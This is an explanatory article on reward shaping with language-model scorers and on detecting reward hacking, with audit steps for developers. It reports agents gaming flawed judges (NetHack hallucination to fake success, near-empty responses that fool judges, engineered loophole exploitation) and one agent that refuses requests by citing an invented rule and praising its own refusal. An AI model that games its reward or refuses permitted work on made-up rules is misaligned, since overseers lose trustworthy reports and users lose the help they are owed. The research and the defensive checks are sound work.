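The scores of the states in between cancel. If the potential of the last state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot change its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. Likewise, from any later state s, shaping lowers the long-run value of every action by Φ(s), which leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

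Errors in Φ don't affect how policies compare, whether they shift it by a constant, change its scale or vary with the state. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that without further knowledge of the environment, adding a reward of any other form may lead to a worse policy.

The guarantee depends on several conditions.

1. The potential must be a score of one state. A comparison with a fixed-order bias is not the difference between two such scores, so its errors do not cancel. The state may include a record of what the agent did earlier.
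2. The developer must use the agent's own discount factor in F.
3. The potential must be zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit.
4. The score that the developer subtracts when the agent leaves a state must match the one added when the agent entered it. Storing each state's score ensures this. A stored error, which can mislead an agent that receives the score directly, is then harmless to the best policy.
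5. If the discount factor is 1, every policy must eventually reach a final state.

Developers can easily miss the third condition. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Entering them from a state with zero potential gives shaped rewards of 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the state with zero reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. Setting both final potentials to zero restores the rewards of 0 and 100. A state that ends one episode can keep its usual potential when it appears in the middle of another.

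The condition also explains why a constant bonus is harmful. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to using the constant potential c/(γ − 1), except at the end of an episode. For the bonus of 0.1 in the earlier example, the potential is −10. Proper shaping raises the potential to zero when the episode ends, which gives the agent 10 on the step that reaches the goal. The direct route then collects 0.39 + 9.61 = 10 in discounted shaping rewards, the same as staying out forever, so the goal's reward of 1 makes the direct route better. A plain bonus of 0.1 per step lacks that final shaping reward.

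The theorem covers only the best policy, not how long the agent takes to find it. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent a perfect potential on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent learned quickly when its initial estimates of each action's long-run value were zero, but did not converge within 100,000 steps when they were −1 or 1. They also note that a small improvement can earn a negative reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a move that raises the potential from 0.950 to 0.955 earns about −0.005.

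### Language-based scores as potentials

Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Their network, LEARN, estimates the probability that an instruction such as "climb down the ladder" is related to the share of time the agent has spent on each action. They trained it on 6,870 descriptions that paid workers wrote for three-second clips of human play. The potential is P(related) − P(unrelated), the same form as P(good) − P(bad). Because this potential depends on past actions, they extended the proof to a state that includes a count of those actions. The proof doesn't cover the end of an episode, where a developer would still have to set the potential to zero.

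The experiments used 15 tasks in which the game gave a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise. After 500,000 steps, agents given LEARN's added reward had completed an average of 1,529 successful episodes, compared with 903 for agents without it. That is 69% more, although the paper reports 60%. Learning was significantly faster on 11 tasks and significantly slower on one, where LEARN had formed poor associations with instructions such as "jump once then down". The final policy was significantly better on eight tasks and significantly worse on none.

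These results fit the theorem, since the bad scores slowed the agent's learning without making its final policy detectably worse. When Goyal and colleagues added random noise to the potential on one task, agents still learned faster than without shaping, even with a lot of noise. The test is less informative about order and label bias, which pushes the agent in the same direction every time.

A related approach puts the language model's advice into the agent's value estimates instead of its rewards. For a fixed potential, shaping is equivalent to adding the potential to the agent's initial estimates, which later experience corrects. In *From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping* (Wu, 2024), GPT-4o supplies high values for helpful actions and low values for unhelpful ones early in training. Across 20 tasks, the method improved on the best alternative by an average of 16.9%. Part of this gain may come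 from selection, because the procedure starts 20 agents and drops the 10 weakest before averaging the results.

### When the score is the only reward

Shaping can guide an agent toward a goal defined by the task's own reward, but it cannot replace that reward. If the task's reward is zero everywhere and the final potential is zero, every policy has a return of −Φ(s₀), so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. Müller and Kudenko likewise note that the incentive to finish at the goal has to come from the original reward.

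The scores that Choi and colleagues used on the island grid show what shaping leaves out. They added the scores directly, so entering the water cost the robot 1. As a potential, the score of the water never counts, because the episode ends there and the final potential has to be zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, the shaping rewards would be:

| Move | Calculation | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
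| From two squares away to the water's edge | 0.99 × (−0.3) − 0.6 | −0.90 |
| From the edge back to two squares away | 0.99 × 0.6 − (−0.3) | 0.89 |
| From the edge into the water | 0 − (−0.3) | 0.30 |

The robot gets a negative reward as it approaches the water and a small positive reward for falling in. Its only lasting reason to stay out of the water is the chance to reach the goal. If a developer wants the water to count as bad in itself, they have to put a penalty into the task's reward or add the score directly. Adding the score directly also adds its errors to the reward.

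Developers who have no task reward can use the score to define the task by keeping the potential of the final state. An episode of N steps then returns γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). Scoring errors at intermediate states still cancel, but the agent now aims for the final state that the scorer rates highest after discounting. It therefore makes sense to use the most scorer calls on states where episodes can end, and to score those states with the answer options in every order.

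In *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained agents on such a reward. They had a language model compare pairs of consecutive states and trained a reward model, σ, on the answers. The reward for each step was the change in score, σ(new state) − σ(old state). This formula has no discount factor and no exception for the final state, so the 1999 theorem doesn't apply. One advantage of omitting the discount factor is that a constant added to every score cancels exactly.

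The method is meant for scorers that make many errors. If a model's repeated answers to the same question split evenly between two states, training gives the states equal scores and the reward is zero. A scorer that answers inconsistently therefore has little influence on the agent.

The table shows how often, in percent, the models ranked two states correctly in three grid tasks. The number after each arrow is for the reward model σ.

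| Scorer | No locked door | One locked door | Two locked doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 69 → 77 | 54 → 55 | 58 → 66 |
| Mixtral | 76 → 89 | 65 → 74 | 60 → 66 |
| Llama-3 70B | 93 → 98 | 89 → 97 | 90 → 96 |
| GPT-4 | 100 → 100 | 98 → 98 | 99 → 99 |

The reward model was usually more accurate than the answers it learned from, because each state's single score has to fit many comparisons. With GPT-4 or Llama-3 70B as the scorer, agents that received the change in score learned fastest and reached the highest rewards. With one answer per pair from Mixtral or Llama-3 8B, agents failed on both tasks with locked doors, whether they received the change in score or the score itself.

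Asking the scorer about each pair more than once helped. Lin and colleagues simulated scorers with 60% to 90% accuracy on the task with two locked doors. Even at 60% accuracy, ten answers per pair brought the agent close to the best possible return. In all four environments tested, agents trained on the change in score, with five answers per pair from Mixtral, learned faster and earned more reward than agents trained on one answer or on the score itself.

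The simulated errors were random and independent, which is the most favorable case for repetition. A scorer that is right 60% of the time on every pair will rank every pair correctly given enough answers, but repetition doesn't help if the scorer is always right on 60% of the pairs and always wrong on the rest. Order and label bias can produce this second kind of error. The paper's example prompt always puts the later state second and asks whether the change was good, and the answer in its one worked example is "yes". A model biased toward "yes" would favor the later state every time.

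The reward also depended on how well the question described the task. For a one-legged hopping robot, the researchers prompted the models to compare speed in consecutive states. The weaker models' rewards then encouraged the robot to go faster, although it only needed to move forward without falling, and agents trained on the score itself did better than those trained on the change in score. Both kinds of reward led to reward hacking unless the researchers adjusted them, for example by applying a fixed penalty at each step. The change in score was less sensitive to the size of that penalty, and it worked well with an ordinary discount factor of 0.99 instead.

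*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models* (Lin, 2025) extends the method to teams of agents. The scorer ranks each pair of states once from each agent's viewpoint, describing the others as teammates, and each agent gets its own score. Lin reports faster learning and higher returns than common alternatives, even with many ranking errors.

As with a pairwise judge, a developer could reduce order bias in this method by swapping the two states in half of the queries. A scorer that always outputs "yes" would then produce rewards close to zero.

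## What agents trained on such scores have done, and how to check for it

A biased reward can give the wrong policy the highest score, but the agent still has to find that policy during training. Researchers have seen agents do this when they can trigger the reward's flaws through what they write, and in one case changing the scorer's prompt changed what the agent learned. No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of option order or labels.

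### Motif and the reworded prompt

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play NetHack, a dungeon game. Between 10% and 20% of the game's screens show a short text message, such as "The door opens." They gave pairs of these messages to Llama 2 70B, which wrote an analysis and then chose the better message or neither. They trained a reward model on its choices for about 500,000 pairs. The agents then received the reward model's score for each message they saw, either alone or added to the game's own reward.

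They set the lower half of the scores to zero and divided each remaining score by the cube of the number of times its message had appeared in the episode. Without that division, agents fell into endless loops, trying to use objects their controls didn't let them use.

An agent trained only on the reward model reached a higher game score than one trained on the game score itself. It killed its pet in 33% of games, while the agent trained on the game score did so in 99%.

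The oracle task gives a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. Agents trained on both rewards succeeded about 30% of the time, while no earlier method had made progress on the task without human demonstrations. But these agents almost never left the first level. They had learned to eat a monster that causes hallucinations and then wait beside another monster until it looked like the oracle, which the game's success check counted as finding the oracle.

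Klissarov and colleagues then reworded the prompt for Llama 2, collected new preferences and trained again. This time the agent went down the dungeon to look for the oracle, as intended. When the task was to maximize the game score, results did not differ significantly between the two prompts, with or without the game's own reward.

The result shows that a modest change to a scorer's prompt can change an agent's whole strategy. It is weaker evidence about wording alone, because the new prompt was not an exact paraphrase of the old one. It asked the model to comment on its uncertainty and to pick the message most likely to show "improvement with respect to the goal". With only one rewording, we also can't tell how often such a change would matter.

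The loophole was in the game's success check, not the reward model. When Klissarov and colleagues changed the check so that hallucinations no longer counted, agents trained with the original prompt still found the real oracle, though less often. The prompt probably influenced which of two ways agents used to earn the same 50 points. The researchers suggest that the score task was more robust because many kinds of play can raise the score. A developer who compared the prompts only on that task would have thought them interchangeable.

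Motif gives little information about order bias. The researchers drew the messages in each pair at random, so a preference for the first or second would mostly have added noise. They did notice that the finished reward favored longer messages, another irrelevant preference.

### Agents that learn to fool a judge

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a flaw in their judge model when a training run collapsed. Their agent earned a reward whenever Qwen2.5-72B judged that its answer matched a reference answer. The agent's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only stock opening phrases, with no reasoning or answer, but the judge kept accepting them. The researchers then tested ten such responses on a range of judges and five sets of questions.

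| Judge | Average rate of false acceptance | Highest rate for one response on one set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Ordinary accuracy tests would have missed the problem, because Qwen2.5-72B's agreement with human graders was 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Having the judge reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false acceptance rate to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's to 40.4%. When the prompt left out the question and showed the judge only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions.

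An empty response resembles the "N/A" input that developers use to estimate a label prior, so a judge that accepts it may be favoring "YES" regardless of the input. That could explain why Qwen2.5-72B accepted each of the ten empty responses on 77% to 91% of the school problems. It doesn't explain why General-Verifier, a judge trained to check answers, accepted one empty response on 67% of harder mathematics problems and another on 1%. Zhao and colleagues recorded verdicts but not probabilities, so they could not tell a label prior from a misreading of the response.

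Retraining the judge on its original 160,000 examples plus 20,000 new ones repaired it. Each new example was only the first sentence of a solution, labeled "NO". The retrained 7B judge agreed with human graders slightly better than Qwen2.5-72B did.

Clearer instructions can also help. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) had Qwen 2.5 7B solve arithmetic puzzles while a frozen copy of the model judged its solutions. An exact checker recorded which solutions were correct but didn't affect the reward. With three of the four judging prompts, the agent found wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its reward drifted away from its true success rate. With the most explicit prompt, it improved about as much as an agent trained with rewards from the exact checker. The prompts also differed in how much they told the judge to verify, so this experiment doesn't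 isolate the effect of wording either.

Simonds and colleagues also used GPT-4o to judge a 7B reasoning model on integration problems. The 7B model improved from 50% to 67%, even though GPT-4o solved only 42%. GPT-4o was less sensitive to the prompt than the Qwen judge and harder to exploit. But the 7B model was still improving when they stopped training because of the cost, so it might have found a flaw in GPT-4o's judging if training had continued. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o does have such flaws, since it sometimes accepts wrong answers.

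*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on the closest match to a reward made from option probabilities. Its judges rated each response from 0 to 9, and the reward was the average rating, weighted by the judge's probabilities after rescaling them to sum to one over the ten ratings. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, supplied the judges' training labels and graded the agents. With every judge that answered directly, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the agent's reward kept rising while its grade from the larger model eventually fell, though the fall came later with bigger judges.

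The next table compares each judge's agreement with the larger model, on a scale where 100 is perfect, with the outcome of training.

| Judge used for the reward | Agreement | Agents' final grade from the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct answer | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, direct answer, with written criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasons first, trained only on correct ratings | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasons first, also trained on the larger model's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
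| 8B, reasons first, also trained on the larger model's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

Agreement on a fixed test set evidently did not predict how a judge would perform as a reward. High grades did not always mean good work, either. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from one of the highest-graded agents and found that it consistently refused the request, cited an invented rule against it and praised its own refusal. The same agent scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Grades had risen slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, so a short trial run would have missed the change.

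### Predicting which flaw training will find

A flaw in the judge can affect training only if the agent sometimes triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in one number,

exposure = N × p × a,

where N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share of the starting agent's responses that follow a given pattern, and a is the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts that pattern. Exposure is the number of undeserved rewards to expect per step.

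Suppose N is 256. An agent uses pattern X in 2% of its responses, and the judge accepts X 60% of the time. It uses pattern Y in 1%, and the judge accepts Y 90% of the time. The exposures are 3.1 for X and 2.3 for Y, so the agent should exploit X first, although the judge accepts Y at a higher rate.

They measured the exposure of 14 patterns and then trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems in 36 runs, using seven judges. The agent learned to exploit the judge in 12 of those runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest acceptance rate in six and the highest starting frequency in two. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 became a problem within the 300 training steps.

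A more accurate judge was not always safer. One judge was right on 97.9% of ordinary answers, but agents exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it came from was right on 93.3%, and agents exploited it in only one of three runs. Of two newer judges, Qwen3.8-27B accepted no pattern more than 1.5% of the time, while Qwen3.6-35B rejected nearly all patterns but accepted one on 84.7% of problems.

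Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. When the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses in a GRPO group, training reinforces each accepted response with a strength of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). This strength is about 1.9 on the hard problems, where q is 20%, and 0.7 on the easy ones, where q is 64%. An undeserved reward therefore influences training more when the agent rarely earns a deserved one.

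The main limitation is that the agent produced these patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Lyu and colleagues had to add them to its earlier training data, and three control runs without them showed no exploitation. The formula also covers only patterns the developer has thought to test.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately built a flaw into the reward by adding 0.5 to a judge's score whenever a response had one chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. Agents exploited the feature in six of eight settings, beginning between steps 68 and 478. They found it sooner when it already tended to accompany good answers. In the medical setting where self-praise earned the bonus, the agent scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 47.4 for an agent trained without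 a bonus.

Option order differs from these flaws because the developer sets it, so an agent cannot choose which letter stands for "good". The agent can gain from the order only by favoring states or responses whose scores it raises, which are mostly the unclear ones. The natural counterpart of exposure is how often the agent visits a state multiplied by the extra reward the order adds in that state. Nobody has tested whether this product predicts what an agent learns.

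### The missing experiment

Many developers now remove order bias as a precaution, without measuring how it would have affected the trained agent. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), Xu and colleagues use a pairwise judge to score every pair of responses in both orders, and average the results to get the reward. With eight responses to a prompt, each takes part in 14 comparisons. They tested how order affects the judge, but did not compare agents trained with different orders.

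The closest comparison is in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4o-mini compared written descriptions of two short robot movements, and a reward model learned from its choices. The researchers asked it about each pair in both orders and discarded the pair if its choice changed. Agents trained without this check did worse. The table gives label accuracy in percent.

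| Task | One order | Both orders, disagreements removed | Pairs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 63.1 | 72.3 | 36.7 |
| Open a door | 60.1 | 65.2 | 37.9 |
| Unlock a door | 66.3 | 71.7 | 34.1 |
| Pull a handle | 61.1 | 67.7 | 37.4 |

If the 72.3% accuracy in the button task covers only the pairs that were kept, and each discarded pair counts as half right, accuracy over all pairs would be 0.633 × 72.3% + 0.367 × 50% = 64.1%, close to the 63.1% measured without the check. For the other tasks, the same calculation also comes within about 2 points of the accuracy measured without the check. The gain in accuracy therefore comes almost entirely from dropping doubtful pairs.

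That probably helped the agents, but it doesn't isolate order bias. The check also removes pairs that are nearly equal and labels that would have changed if Tu and colleagues had repeated the question in the same order. When they kept the disputed pairs as ties, learning was less efficient, which suggests that the choice of pairs itself mattered.

A cleaner experiment would change only the order effect. Let L₁ be the log-odds of "good" over "bad" when "good" comes first, and L₂ the log-odds when it comes second. The agent's reward would be

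r = (L₁ + L₂)/2 + α × (L₁ − L₂)/2.

This is the average over both orders when α = 0, L₁ when α = 1, and L₂ when α = −1. Values of 2 and −2 exaggerate the bias, which would show how much margin there is. Every version uses the same two scorer calls, and the environment would record the true return without giving it to the agent.

Another set of agents should be trained on the averaged score plus a constant equal to the mean order effect over a fixed set of states. If these agents fail in the same way as agents with α = 1, the constant offset caused the failure. If they do well and the agents with α = 1 fail, the cause is variation in the bias between states. Repeating the experiment with the letters swapped would separate position bias from label bias.

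The tasks should include one where the agent can end the episode early, one with fixed-length episodes, and one where the agent writes text. A constant offset should cause trouble only in the first. Choi and colleagues' island grid would be an easy place to start.

Agents trained with the same scorer share its bias even if their random seeds differ, so the experiment also needs many combinations of scorer and prompt. If the difference in true return between α = 1 and α = 0 has a standard deviation of 10 points across combinations, the experiment needs about 32 combinations for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 5 points.

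### Checks before training

Measuring a reward model's accuracy on pairs is a poor substitute for training an agent with its rewards. *Event2Reward* (2026) describes a robot reward model that picked the successful recording from a pair 92.6% of the time when that recording came first and 99.3% when it came second. On the four tasks used for reinforcement learning, the model was at least 98% accurate in either order. Yet agents trained with its progress scores averaged 19.4% on a measure of success over all of training, compared with 36.7% for a version trained on a different objective. The pair comparisons did not test the progress scores, which came from a separate output of the model.

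Before a full run, a developer can do the following.

1. Sort a sample of states by reward and read those at the top and bottom, as Klissarov and colleagues did with game messages. Sorting by the difference between the two orders shows where order has the most influence.
2. Score blank, irrelevant and unfinished responses. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses from the starting agent, about 5% of what one run produces, to see how often each pattern occurred. A pattern with a high exposure needs a repair before training.
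3. Check the program around the scorer. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system that rewrote a judge's prompt to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. It deleted the scoring criteria, the judge stopped producing readable ratings, and the program silently recorded a 3 each time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system kept the broken prompt. A reward program that fills in missing label probabilities needs a count of how often it does so.
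4. Include a few cases that no honest agent can pass. In one of Wahi's test suites, an impossible case included by accident exposed agents that were reading stored answers. They scored 100%, but only 68.1% without access to the files. In NetHack, a test game with no oracle would have exposed the hallucinating agents.

### Checks during training

Lyu and colleagues tested their agents every 10 steps, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tested every 20. Similar intervals suit a text-writing agent, while a gridworld agent that takes 100,000 steps could have 30 checks spread evenly over training.

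At each check, the developer can collect about 400 states that the current agent visits, score them in both orders, and recompute the flip rate and label prior. A lower flip rate may just mean that the agent now encounters clearer cases. With a pairwise judge, the developer should also track how often the verdict favors the first position, as Jia and colleagues did.

If the reward uses one fixed order, the developer can compare it with the average reward over both orders on the same states. These figures are from an invented run.

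| Training step | Fixed-order reward | Averaged reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 300 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

The fixed-order reward doubles after step 100, but the averaged reward hardly moves, so nearly all the apparent progress comes from order bias. If the gap between the two rewards has a standard deviation of 0.3 across states, its average over 400 independent states has a standard error of 0.015. The rise in the gap at step 200 is far too large to be chance. A constant gap is less worrying because it is only an offset. For an agent already trained on averaged scores, the comparison should instead use the paraphrases that the developer set aside when choosing the prompt.

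These measurements cannot detect an error that is the same in both orders. To detect one, the developer needs the true return or, if that is unavailable, another scorer. *Rubric Dropout* grades the agent's responses to unfamiliar prompts with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. It then tracks how far their scores differ and what share of criteria only the training judge marks as met. The stronger judge can also be wrong, and the invented refusals fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. When the task has a measurable result, such as whether the robot reached the goal dry, that result is better evidence than a second judge's score.

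Someone also has to look at what the agent does. The most useful examples to check are those with the highest reward, those on which the scorers disagree most, and a random sample. An automatic alert can easily catch a sudden drop in response length, like the one in Zhao and colleagues' run. The fabricated refusals and the hallucinated oracle both scored well, and the researchers found them by reading the text and watching the game.

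### When to stop or refit

Training should stop if the training reward has kept rising at two checks in a row but the true return or held-out score hasn't. The developer should then go back to the last agent saved before the two diverged. Requiring two checks reduces false alarms, and Lyu and colleagues used a similar rule to define exploitation. The held-out set has to be large enough for a reliable comparison. Most of Wahi's had only four to eight cases, so a single case could change the pass rate by 12 to 25 points.

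If the true return is still rising but the label prior has drifted, the developer only needs to refit the prior and recompute the stored rewards. If the gap between orders is growing, the developer should switch to the averaged score, because a single new prior cannot correct a bias that varies by state.

Blocking a single exploit gives little protection. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues made the judge reject the first pattern that the agent had exploited in an earlier run, but a different pattern emerged only 10 to 20 steps later than the original had. Rewriting the judge's instructions isn't reliable either. Wahi revised one judge's criteria four times, but its exact agreement with reference ratings never rose above the original 46.3%. Asking the judge for its explanation before its rating raised agreement to 51.9%.

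After any repair, the developer should repeat the audit on the agent that will continue training. An agent that has learned to exploit a flaw produces the exploiting pattern far more often than the original agent did, so even if the repaired judge accepts that pattern only occasionally, the agent could earn enough undeserved rewards to keep producing it.
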